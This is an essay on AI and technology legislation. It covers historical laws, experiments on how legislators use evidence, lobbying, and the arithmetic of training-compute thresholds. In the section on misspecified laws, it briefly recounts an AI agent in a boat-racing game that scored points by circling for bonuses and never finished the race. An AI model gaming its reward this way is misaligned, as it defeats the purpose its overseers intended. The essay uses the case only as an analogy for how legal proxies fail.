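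Better engines and radar account for much of the improvement, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. No similar country lacks an air-safety regulator, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the Act caused. But no airline could have prevented mid-air collisions alone, and shared control of the airspace addresses that problem directly.

In the drug and aviation laws, Congress set the aim and left most of the details to an agency. But Parliament wrote the distance between the flag and the vehicle into the statute.

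### Computers and the internet

In 1984 Congress passed its first law against computer crime, and two years later it expanded that law into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Legislators were thinking of skilled criminals who broke into government and financial systems. The Act punished people who used a computer without permission or exceeded their "authorized access". In 1996 Congress extended the Act to practically every computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors and employers could now argue that an employee who checked personal email at work, against company policy, had broken a federal anti-hacking law.

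Dickinson uses this as his main case study. In 2021, 35 years after the Act passed, the Supreme Court rejected the broad reading by six votes to three. The law treated using a computer without permission as a proxy for hacking, which worked reasonably well when few people had access to a computer and badly once most people did. Dickinson doesn't estimate how many people the broad reading harmed, so the size of the damage is unclear.

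The Communications Decency Act of 1996, Congress's first major attempt to regulate what appears on the internet, made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. Courts blocked the indecency rules within months, before they could do much good or harm. The Supreme Court struck them down in June 1997 because they restricted too much lawful speech between adults.

Section 230 of the same Act survived and became one of the most important internet laws in the world. It protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress wrote it partly in response to a 1995 New York court ruling that the online service Prodigy was liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a service that moderated nothing would have been safer from lawsuits. Supporters credit Section 230 with making online forums and reviews possible, while critics blame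 it for leaving victims of abuse without a remedy. Dickinson objects that it gives online firms a protection that offline ones lack. No study can compare today's internet with one that developed without the law.

Matthew Barnett gave the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 as his example of a botched technology law. Its anti-circumvention rule forbids people to break the digital locks on copyrighted works or to sell tools that break them. Congress wanted to stop piracy, but breaking a lock is only a proxy for illegal copying. A program that defeated the encryption on DVDs was circulating by 1999, so the rule did not keep such tools away from pirates. Companies also tried to use the rule against competitors. A printer maker sued a company that sold chips for replacement toner cartridges, and a maker of garage-door openers sued the seller of a compatible remote control. Both lost on appeal.

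The Act lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions every three years, which has helped, but not reliably. When an exemption for unlocking mobile phones lapsed in 2013, Congress had to pass a law the following year to restore it. Plenty of evidence shows that the rule has side effects, but there is little evidence on how much piracy it prevents.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people rights over their personal data and lets regulators fine companies up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. It fails the selection rule too, because it replaced a 1995 directive and followed no particular disaster. But researchers have measured its costs better than those of most technology laws.

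The most striking estimate is in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), one of several studies Dickinson cites. Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave and that half as many new apps arrived. In their model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, the GDPR reduced the value consumers got from apps by about a third in the long run.

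There are good reasons to be careful with that number. App stores lose abandoned apps all the time, and developers selling in Europe faced the new law on the same date, so the study relies heavily on timing to identify the law's effect. Consumers also lose less when an app nobody opens disappears than when a popular one does. The model's adjustment for this depends on a guess about how many of the missing apps would have become popular. The model also leaves out the value of privacy, which the GDPR was mainly meant to protect.

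Other studies that Dickinson cites found smaller effects. Samuel Goldberg and colleagues found that, across more than a thousand online firms, recorded page views and online sales from European users fell by about 12 percent, partly because users who refused tracking no longer appeared in the records. Guy Aridor and colleagues compared travel websites that the law covered with ones it didn't. An intermediary that tracked travellers saw 12.5 percent fewer of them. The law was meant to reduce tracking, and the remaining travellers were worth more to advertisers, which offset part of the loss.

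### The fight over Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 dealt with accounting fraud, not technology, but it is a useful case because Congress passed it in a hurry after a scandal and researchers have studied it heavily. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The House passed a bill the following April, and the Senate acted in July, when the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed and elections were four months away.

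Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, made the best-known case against the law. She examined four of its requirements: boards had to appoint audit committees made up entirely of independent directors, auditors could no longer sell many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, companies could not lend money to their executives, and chief executives had to certify the accounts. Romano argued that campaigners had promoted some of these ideas for years and used Enron's collapse to get them passed. She also argued that Congress ignored existing research suggesting they wouldn't work.

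Romano collected sixteen studies of whether fully independent audit committees improved a company's performance or reduced false accounting. Ten found no benefit and one had inconsistent results. Five found a benefit, but she thought three of those used seriously flawed methods. A few studies suggested that having a director with financial expertise was more useful than full independence, but Congress required companies only to disclose whether they had one.

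These studies compared companies that had mostly chosen their own committees. Romano notes that better-run companies may choose better directors, which would make the directors look more useful than they are. But if companies with shaky accounts appoint independent directors to reassure investors, a real benefit might not show up in the data. Her four requirements also left out the Act's new regulator for auditors, which turned out to be one of its most important parts.

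Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, accepted that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was unevenly drafted but thought it appeared to have improved corporate governance. He believed the attacks on it were so fierce partly because it contradicted some academics' theory of corporate law. Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, also challenged the accepted view of the Act. Boyle and Grace-Webb (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley and its aftermath*, counted 528 studies of the Act in a single research database and concluded that it had some benefits but had raised the costs of auditing and compliance.

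Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 papers and could not determine whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had done more good than harm. Companies hated section 404 most, because it made them pay auditors to examine their internal safeguards against fraud and error. In 2007 the new audit regulator relaxed the requirements. Most companies that answered a large government survey said the changes had cut their costs by at least 25 percent a year. Congress permanently exempted small companies from the audit requirement in 2010.

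Critics had predicted that the Act would drive companies off American stock markets, and some did leave. Between 2002 and 2004, 370 companies took their shares off the public register, compared with 114 in the four years before. But these companies tended to be small and to have weak accounts, so some of the exits may have protected investors. Another study in the review, which compared American companies with foreign ones before and after the Act, found no overall increase in buyouts that took companies private. Such buyouts increased only among companies worth less than $30 million, and section 404's audit requirement never applied to companies that small. Fewer companies went public, but that decline began in 2001, before the Act, and exempting small companies did not reverse it.

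Even managers disagreed about whether the Act was worth it. In a 2005 survey, 83 percent of finance chiefs at large companies said the Act had increased investors' confidence, but only 33 percent said it had reduced fraud. In the government survey of 2008 and 2009, 19 percent of companies thought section 404 had brought them a net benefit, and another 20 percent thought its benefits equaled its costs.

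Coates and Srinivasan explain why a large body of research settled so little. Researchers can add up audit bills, but the benefits are mostly prevented frauds, which are at least ten times harder to estimate. The same problem affects nearly every safety law. Published figures will tend to measure a law's costs, so someone who counts only measured effects will judge laws too harshly.

### Leaded petrol and the cost of waiting

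A base rate of bad laws leaves out the harm done where legislatures passed nothing. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 because it made engines run more smoothly, although doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. The following year several workers who made the additive died, and some cities and states banned leaded petrol. In 1926 a federal committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a general ban, and it asked for more research. The government did not pay for that research, so the industry funded most of it for decades.

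Congress gave regulators strong powers over fuel only in 1970, and the Environmental Protection Agency began reducing lead in petrol a few years later. The average American's blood lead level fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the amount of lead used in petrol. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. The figure comes from a model, and the true loss could be quite different, but even a tenth of that estimate would be a huge loss.

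Leaded petrol is itself a famous case, picked because it went badly, so it can't show how often waiting does harm. But it shows that waiting can do more harm than any bad law described here, and that waiting won't necessarily produce more research when the companies with the data have no reason to publish it.

### The case for general law and the courts

Dickinson prefers courts to new statutes because existing laws concern what people do to each other, and the tool they use rarely matters. Theft is illegal whether the thief carries a sword or a 3D-printed gun. Courts also hear about a real injury from two parties who both want to win. A special statute adds duties to the old ones and gives lobbyists a chance to renegotiate principles that everyone had accepted.

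He concedes that new technology "very often" requires some legal innovation, but expects that courts can provide most of it. When a language model falsely accuses someone of a crime, for example, the developer can be liable under ordinary defamation law if it designed the model badly or kept publishing the claim after learning it was false. When a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and nobody can find the fault, courts can leave the loss to insurance, hold the manufacturer liable without proof of carelessness, or presume carelessness and make the manufacturer disprove it. A judge let a large case about sudden acceleration in Toyota cars go ahead even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a specific software bug.

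Dickinson uses elevators to warn against special laws. Courts applied the ordinary duty of care to them, but legislatures still passed detailed rules about ropes, brakes and operators. Some were silly, such as Minnesota's requirement for licensed elevator attendants only in cities with more than 50,000 people. Others covered safety clutches and automatic doors, and court cases in his footnotes suggest that these were useful because they helped prevent accidents whose victims could struggle to win in court. In 1880, a man who had fallen down an elevator shaft in New York lost his case because he could not show how the door had come to be open. In 1895, a Wisconsin court rejected a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the injured person had no contract with it.

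The drug law is even harder to square with Dickinson's argument. After the sulfanilamide deaths, families could sue the company, but a lawsuit could not test the next drug before children took it. Thalidomide in the United States looks very much like a disaster that an early law narrowly averted, though Dickinson writes that the history of technology is not a record of such disasters. Lawsuits were no better suited to leaded petrol, because no parent could prove whose exhaust had harmed a particular child.

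General wording does not always protect a law from going out of date either. The computer crime law's term "authorized access" was too broad. Dickinson notes that the Copyright Act of 1976 ran into difficulty with home video recorders even though Congress had tried to make it neutral between technologies. He also mentions that Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a standard of reasonable driving in 1995. The experiment ended in 1998, when the state's highest court ruled the standard too vague to enforce.

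His argument is more convincing as an explanation of who repairs bad laws. Judges struck down the indecency rules, narrowed the computer crime law and stopped companies from using copyright to block rival toner cartridges. They also handle fraud well, because the victim knows about the loss and can often identify the culprit. Courts are much less useful when harm is spread thinly over millions of people, takes decades to appear, or is too large for any company to pay for.

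### A range for the base rate

The table sorts the eight laws by whether they had a serious design fault and whether they did lasting net harm. A law had a serious design fault if a major provision missed its target or caused large costs that better drafting could have avoided. It did lasting net harm if, as a whole, it left people worse off than they would have been without it. Leaded petrol is not included because the table covers only laws.

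| Law | Meets the selection rule? | Serious design fault? | Lasting net harm? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law, 1938 | Yes | No | No | Kept thalidomide off the American market |
| Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | Yes | No | No | Put one agency in charge of the airspace |
| Communications Decency Act, 1996 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Indecency rules struck down; people still argue over Section 230 |
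| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Reached ordinary computer use until 2021 |
| Copyright anti-circumvention rule, 1998 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Hit legitimate rivals; effect on piracy unclear |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | High early costs, later reduced; benefits hard to measure |
| GDPR, in force 2018 | No | Disputed | Disputed | Fewer apps, set against privacy gains that nobody has priced |
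| Locomotives Act, 1865 | No | Yes | Probably | Held vehicles to walking pace |

Four of the eight laws clearly had a serious design fault, and two more arguably did, which gives a range of 50 to 75 percent. Without the two laws that fail the selection rule, three or four of the remaining six had such a fault, which gives a similar range of 50 to 67 percent.

Lasting net harm is much harder to establish. Only the Locomotives Act probably qualifies, and applying the rule strictly excludes it, leaving six laws with none counted as harmful. The risk still isn't zero, so I use Laplace's correction, a common one for small samples. It adds one to the number of harmful cases and two to the total, which gives one in eight, or about 12 percent. Keeping all eight laws, and counting the Locomotives Act and half of the five disputed laws as harmful, gives 3.5 out of eight, or 44 percent. A fair range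 is therefore about 10 to 45 percent.

Both ranges reflect disagreement about how to classify these laws, and the small sample adds more uncertainty. Even if the eight laws were a random sample, finding four with serious faults would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 16 to 84 percent. The sample isn't random, because all eight are famous, and laws that fail are probably more likely to become famous. A better estimate would need a full list of laws that meet the rule, classified by people who don't know what result is expected.

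## How far legislatures respond to evidence

The record of earlier laws gives a starting estimate of how often legislatures in general pass badly designed laws. A particular legislature may do better or worse, depending partly on its responsiveness to evidence, meaning how much a change in the evidence about a measure affects whether the legislature adopts, rejects or amends it.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose legislators propose 100 AI bills, 30 of them good and 70 bad. If the legislature passes one bill in ten regardless of quality, it enacts three good laws and seven bad ones, so 30 percent of its laws are good. If it passes good bills three times as readily, at 30 percent instead of 10, it enacts nine good laws and seven bad ones, and the share rises to 56 percent. More generally, if a share *g* of the bills is good and good bills pass *r* times as readily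 as bad ones, the share of good laws is

*rg* / (*rg* + 1 − *g*).

The table applies this formula to two sets of bills. All its numbers are illustrative.

| How much more readily good bills pass (*r*) | Good laws if 30% of bills are good | Good laws if 50% of bills are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 30% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 34% | 55% |
| 2 | 46% | 67% |
| 3 | 56% | 75% |
| 7 | 75% | 88% |

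Improving the bills a legislature starts with helps almost as much as improving how it chooses among them. A legislature that ignores evidence but starts with 50 good bills out of 100 ends up with 50 percent good laws. One that starts with 30 good bills but is three times as likely to pass a good bill as a bad one ends up with 56 percent. Amendments can also improve the bills before the vote. If a committee repairs 20 of the 70 bad bills, the number of good ones rises from 30 to 50, and the right-hand column applies instead of the middle one.

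Measuring *r* directly is hard because someone would first have to establish which bills were good. Experiments have measured parts of it, such as whether politicians interpret evidence correctly and whether governments adopt what works.

### Experiments on legislators

The political scientist Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, ran the closest thing to a direct test, in the lower house of an unnamed American state. A staff member of the house's Veterans Caucus briefed 76 legislators, nearly all of them in person, on four bills each, drawn at random from sixteen bills meant to help veterans. The briefings covered the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they were briefed on (304 pairings of legislator and bill) and 8.1 percent of the bills they weren't (912 pairings).

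That result shows that information changes what legislators do, but not that they can tell good bills from bad ones. If briefings made legislators more willing to support every bill, more bills would pass, but they would be no better on average.

Evidence from one of the sixteen bills suggests that a critical briefing can reduce support for a flawed bill. The sponsor had made a drafting error serious enough that powerful lobbyists opposed the bill, and the briefing on it was critical. Legislators assigned to that briefing were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. Zelizer warns against relying on a single bill that he picked out afterwards. The sponsor had also corrected the error by the time he asked for cosponsors during the floor debate, so some legislators were apparently still holding it against the bill. Frontier AI changes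 quickly, and an old briefing could mislead legislators in the same way.

The briefings mainly influenced legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. They also filled a gap, because none of the 579 lobbyists registered in the state represented veterans and the legislature had no veterans committee. Legislators working on AI hear from plenty of people, so one more briefing will probably influence them less.

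A repeat of the study in the same chamber the following year produced weaker evidence. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) report that legislators supported 26.7 percent of the bills in the staff-briefing group and 16.3 percent in the control group. But two popular bills had, by chance, ended up in the briefing group more often than expected. Adjusting for this reduced the gain to 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1. The data are consistent with both no effect and an effect as large as the first study's.

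Research on Danish city councillors is more discouraging. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) invited all 2,445 councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. The councillors saw made-up performance figures for two suppliers of a public service and had to say which supplier did better. The figures took some work to read, but only one answer was correct. Some councillors saw the suppliers labelled A and B, while others saw them labelled public and private. The researchers had already asked everyone how they felt about private companies running public services.

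With the public and private labels, councillors tended to misread figures that contradicted their attitudes. In Baekgaard and colleagues' third experiment, more evidence, all pointing the same way, strengthened the influence of prior attitudes, although the researchers had expected it to overcome the misreading. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports the same pattern for schools, road maintenance and rehabilitation after surgery, and largely similar results among ordinary voters.

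Politicians may also be harder to help than voters. Christensen and Moynihan tested whether people reason more carefully when they have to justify their reading of the figures. Voters did, but Danish politicians did not. One explanation is that unusually stubborn people go into politics. Christensen and Moynihan lean towards the job itself as the explanation, because the voters who improved were the ones most interested in politics. If selection were the cause, those voters should have responded more like politicians. They call this evidence suggestive.

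Few of the Danish councillors are full-time politicians, and they answered a survey where a wrong answer had no consequences for them. In a real council meeting, opponents would have good reason to point out a misreading. The left and right have also long disagreed about outsourcing, which the researchers chose because it provokes strong feelings. American politicians have not yet split as clearly along these lines over AI, as the Senate's lopsided vote against a moratorium on state laws suggests. The Danish result is therefore most worrying where an AI question turns into a familiar one, such as whether business needs more regulation. It is a weaker guide to how a legislator would read an unfamiliar technical result, such as a test of whether a model helps people make a pathogen.

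### Experiments on mayors and officials

The most encouraging evidence comes from Brazil. The second of two experiments in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) involved 1,818 mayors who were due to attend a national convention. The researchers invited a random group to a 45-minute session about research on a simple policy, sending taxpayers reminder letters, which earlier trials had found gets more people to pay. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came. When the researchers surveyed local officials 15 to 24 months later, 32 percent of municipalities in the control group were sending reminders, and attending the session had raised the chance by 10 percentage points.

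This is a real change in policy more than a year after a short talk. But the letters were cheap and politically harmless, they brought in money, and a Brazilian mayor can order them without winning a majority vote. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked equally well. An AI statute costs some companies money and has to get through committees and floor votes, so the Brazilian figure probably overstates how readily a legislature would act on good evidence about AI.

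The experiment also bears on Tabarrok's worry about politicians with short time horizons. Mayors who could not run again were about as likely to attend and to adopt the letters as those who could. This is weak evidence against the idea that only the next election keeps politicians interested, though the letters bring in unpaid taxes soon enough to be useful within one term.

In their other experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, to guess how much a program for young children would raise test scores. The officials could then give up lottery tickets for a trip to the United States in exchange for results from a real study. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36 under the researchers' assumptions. Those who saw a result moved their guess about a third of the way towards it. About a quarter didn't change their guess at all, though rounding in the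 answers may exaggerate that share. On average, the officials did not favor results that confirmed what they already believed.

The Danish and Brazilian findings are consistent if politicians resist evidence mainly on subjects tied to their political identity. The studies' designs could also explain the contrast, since the Danes had to interpret a set of figures while the Brazilians saw a single number.

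Even willing readers may misjudge how much a study can tell them. Someone who weighs evidence correctly, under standard assumptions, revises an estimate like this:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

Here *k* is the variance of the old estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, divided by the sum of that variance and the study's variance. Suppose an official expects a program to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points and a study reports an increase of 6. If the two variances are equal, *k* is one half and the new estimate is 4. If the study's variance is nine times that of the old estimate, *k* is one tenth and the new estimate is 2.4.

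Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested whether people make this distinction by surveying 400 respondents, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly mid-level government officials, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Respondents first stated their expectations for a program. They then saw invented results two points better or worse than they expected, with confidence intervals of random width, and gave new estimates.

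They changed their views more in response to good news than to bad. They also paid too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals, which show how precise a result is. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect a program's effect to be almost 10 percent larger than the evidence justified. The Brazilian officials made a similar mistake with sample sizes. A Colombian study had nearly eleven times as many participants as a Jamaican one. By Hjort and colleagues' rough calculation, officials should have given it about eleven times as much weight relative to their own guesses, but they gave it 1.8 times as much.

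Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in these biases between policymakers and researchers, so handing the decision to experts would not remove them. Policymakers did start out more confident than researchers, though they reported knowing less about the programs. People weighed precision better when they saw the sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. Someone briefing a legislator on tests of an AI model could likewise state how many times the testers ran each test.

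American cities made little use of evidence even under favourable conditions. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which redesigns government letters and emails to, for example, get more people to pay fines on time. City staff had helped design each trial and the changes cost little, but the cities adopted the new version after only 27 percent of the trials.

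Cities used the new approach after 25 percent of the trials in which it had done worse than the old one, and after 30 percent of those in which it had done significantly better. If that difference carried over to legislatures, *r* would be 1.2, and the legislature in the example would end up with 34 percent good laws. Cities adopted 38 percent of the most effective third of the changes and 17 percent of the least effective third. That would give an *r* of about 2.2, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance.

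Adoption depended far more on whether the city already sent a letter of that kind. Cities kept the improved version in 14 of 21 cases where they had revised an existing message, but in only 6 of 52 where the message was new. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to inertia, since rewording a letter that goes out every month is easier than setting up a new mailing. When they asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes, priority from their leaders ranked near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

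These administrators were deciding about letters, and nobody was campaigning against them. Legislators face more opposition but also more scrutiny, so *r* could be higher or lower for an AI bill. The finding about routines probably applies to legislatures better than the percentages do. New evidence about a model is more likely to change a law if a committee is already scheduled to consider it.

### How evidence reaches legislators

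Most legislators never read the research and rely on staff and each other instead. In Zelizer's experiments, legislators who missed a briefing but shared an office with someone who had received it also became more likely to support the bill. This second-hand effect was nearly 80 percent as large as the effect of the briefing itself, and it appeared only for bills that reached the floor, where members had to take a position.

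A legislature can therefore rely on a few members who understand AI, provided their colleagues trust them. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, has a degree in computer science, and Representative Jay Obernolte has a master's in artificial intelligence. But a trusted member's mistakes also spread to colleagues.

Committees have a similar role. Before Zelizer's experiments, the same legislature abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs in a general reorganisation. The typical House member cosponsored 12.5 percent of veterans bills in the last session with the committee and 4.7 percent in the first session without it, while support for other bills did not fall similarly. The drop is consistent with members losing a source of information, though something else may have changed at the same time.

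Discussion can make legislators more willing to support the other party's bills. In another of Zelizer's experiments, a bipartisan group of first-term legislators discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. Legislators normally support fewer bills from the other party, even when their voting records suggest they agree with the sponsor. Discussion nearly eliminated that gap. Such discussion could be useful for AI bills, whose supporters often come from both parties and want different things.

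Hearings are the most visible way for evidence to reach legislators and perhaps the easiest to skew, because members hear only the people a committee invites. By one count, most participants in the Senate hearings that Leach studied came from industry.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technologies and set out the choices they presented. Its board was drawn equally from both parties and both chambers. The office produced about 750 reports and other publications. It closed in 1995, after a new Republican majority that had promised to shrink government stopped funding it. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so a future Congress could reopen it by funding it again.

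Several organisations now do parts of the job. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, began trying out technology assessments in 2002 and in 2019 set up a science and technology team, which has published assessments of generative AI. The Congressional Research Service writes briefings and answers members' questions. Outside groups also place technical fellows in congressional offices, which helps, but the fellows' funders may have their own views on policy. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI catastrophe, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy through the Horizon Institute.

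The European Parliament has its own technology assessment panel, and South Korea's National Assembly has a research service. Such bodies can't ensure that legislators foresee new technologies. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act barely addressed general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add most of the rules for them during negotiations.

American state legislatures differ in how much time they have to consider evidence. California's legislators work full time, while Utah's meet for 45 days a year and Colorado's for 120. A short session leaves little time to commission research on a bill and wait for the results, so part-time legislators depend more on whoever brings them a finished draft.

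Few studies have directly measured how much legislators know about AI. In a 2025 paper, Sophia Hatz and colleagues reported surveys of American local officials from 2022 and 2023. Many said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, although a majority supported government oversight of it. Local officials are a rough stand-in for state legislators or members of Congress, and the surveys are old for this subject. Self-assessment is also a doubtful measure, because the policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's study combined more confidence with less familiarity. A better test would be to ask legislators factual questions, such as what a compute threshold measures or which companies a pending bill covers.

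### Lobbying as competition for evidence

Companies pay lobbyists to compete for legislators' limited attention. OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, counted more than 450 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023, roughly three times as many as in 2022. AI companies and investors later spent heavily on the 2026 elections. These figures indicate how much companies want to influence policy, but not how much they succeed.

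Camp and colleagues tried to measure success directly. In the veterans experiment, a disabled veteran who campaigned for the bills gave the same kind of briefing as the staff member. Legislators supported 13.5 percent of the bills in his group, slightly less than in the control group. Three more experiments each covered about 200 members of a highly professional legislature in a northern state. For each funding program at stake, college lobbyists emailed information to about half of the members, chosen at random. None of the three experiments detectably increased members' public support.

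These results don't show that lobbying is ineffective. The email experiments measured support by whether legislators tweeted about the funding, and at most 3.4 percent did in any group. Nobody tweeted in the last experiment, so it could hardly have detected a modest effect. Camp and colleagues suggest that nonpartisan staff are more credible than advocates, but after their own adjustment, the gap between the staff member and the veteran was only about five points, which could easily be due to chance. None of these lobbyists was working for a technology company with billions of dollars at stake.

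More importantly, the bills in these experiments were largely finished. Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when someone decides which problems deserve a bill and what the first draft contains. Such influence would change the share of good bills in the table above, but not *r*. Anthropic attempted this kind of influence with its draft bill.

Research on AI companies also points to the early stages of policymaking. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Agenda-setting came up as a route for industry influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. The experts mainly feared that companies would bring about weak rules, no rules, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. These are opinions from people who may share the same assumptions,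 so they are better for identifying routes of influence than for judging how much influence companies have through each one.

When a law matches a lobbyist's request, the match alone doesn't show why lawmakers made that choice. In 2023 TIME published a paper in which OpenAI had argued to European officials that GPT-3, an early model, was not in itself a high-risk system. The text that the European Parliament later approved did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. OpenAI may have persuaded lawmakers, or they may have reached the same view independently, since a label that covers every use of a general-purpose model is hard to defend.

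Companies can also delay legislation by asking for more research. Such a request sounds reasonable at any stage, and people disagree about how much evidence a legislature should require before it acts. The makers of leaded petrol benefited from such a request for decades.

Companies reply that legislators need what companies know, and they are largely right. Only the developer knows what its unreleased models can do, how long its safety tests take, and, until it chooses to publish the figure, how much computing power a training run used. A legislature that refused to listen to companies would make Dickinson's knowledge problem worse, and might set a threshold that catches the wrong models or a deadline that no one can meet. Political scientists also describe a good deal of lobbying as a subsidy, in which lobbyists supply research and drafting to legislators who already agree with them. On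 that account, lobbying helps overworked legislators do more of what they already wanted to do, though it helps most on subjects that someone will pay for.

Legislators have difficulty knowing which of a company's claims to believe. Hearing from several companies helps when their interests conflict, because each has a reason to expose the others' exaggerations, but it doesn't help much when they all want lighter rules. In that case, legislators need someone who can see the same information but has no stake in lighter rules, such as a government testing body or an outside auditor. Laws that require companies to report test results, with penalties for false statements, also make their claims easier to trust. This is an argument for transparency laws even when nobody yet knows what stricter rules should require, because they would give a later legislature better evidence.

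### Signs to look for in a legislature

On a subject as contested as frontier AI, it seems reasonable to assume that *r* is between 1 and 2 unless there is specific evidence of something better. With 30 good bills in 100, that gives between 30 and 46 percent good laws. Anyone can look for such evidence in public records, staff lists and the successive drafts of a bill:

- **Changes between drafts.** Compare the text before and after an important test result or expert report, such as the one California commissioned before it passed SB 53. Changes that follow the findings are a good sign, especially if they cost the sponsor political support.
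- **Popular bills that fail.** Passing a well-liked bill with evidence behind it shows little, because it might have passed anyway. It is more telling when members drop or repair a popular proposal after learning that it has a flaw.
- **Technical staff.** Find out how many people working for the relevant committee could read a model evaluation unaided, how long they have been there, and who pays them.
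- **Witnesses.** Count how many had no financial stake in the bill, and how many of those had seen inside information. Then check whether members repeat claims with their qualifications intact.
- **Requests from lobbyists.** Set the bill beside the companies' written submissions. Where the wording matches, look for a public explanation and for any sign that someone outside the industry checked the claim behind it.
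- **Support across parties.** If members accept a technical finding only when their own party presents it, more evidence may not help.
- **A regular slot for new evidence.** Look for a committee or agency that has to report on the law at set intervals, and check whether anyone acted on its last report.

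## Whether a law's wording covers the right AI systems

A legislature can weigh the evidence well and still write a law that covers the wrong systems, because the proxy it uses to identify dangerous systems does not track the danger. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024), by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, examines how this happens, using an idea from AI safety research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that it would earn them by racing. It scored more by circling in one spot and hitting the same bonuses repeatedly, and it never finished the race.

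### How a purpose and a proxy come apart

To illustrate the problem, Winter and Bullock use a rule made famous by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, "no vehicles in the park". If the rule exists to protect visitors from diesel fumes, it is overinclusive, because it also bans vehicles that don't burn diesel. If it exists to stop loud music, it is underinclusive, because people can carry speakers into the park on foot. Some mismatch is worth accepting. A 55-mile-per-hour speed limit forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but it is far easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

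Sometimes a law covers the wrong systems from the start because it was poorly drafted. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so loosely that it covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. In other cases, the wording fits at first but stops fitting as the technology changes.

American export controls on supercomputers went wrong in this second way. The government wanted to keep powerful computers from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 it defined a supercomputer as any machine with a theoretical speed of more than 195 million operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the Clinton administration raised the limit six times, to 85 billion by the end of 2000, more than 400 times the original figure. By then, engineers could link ordinary computers into clusters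 that outperformed most supercomputers. Anyone who could buy enough small machines could get around a limit on large ones, wherever the government set it. Even so, the government kept this measure until 2006.

Officials easily changed the number, but they were much slower to accept that the speed of a single machine no longer indicated what a buyer could do.

### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

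Compute thresholds count floating-point operations, or FLOP, the additions and multiplications that computers perform while training a model. For most language models, a simple approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). The 6 arises because training takes about two operations per parameter per token to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it.

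A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, was about this size. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This model reaches 63 percent of that threshold. Training it on 24 trillion tokens instead would take it just over.

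Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well short of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and several state measures. An American frontier law can therefore exclude a model that counts as a systemic risk under EU rules.

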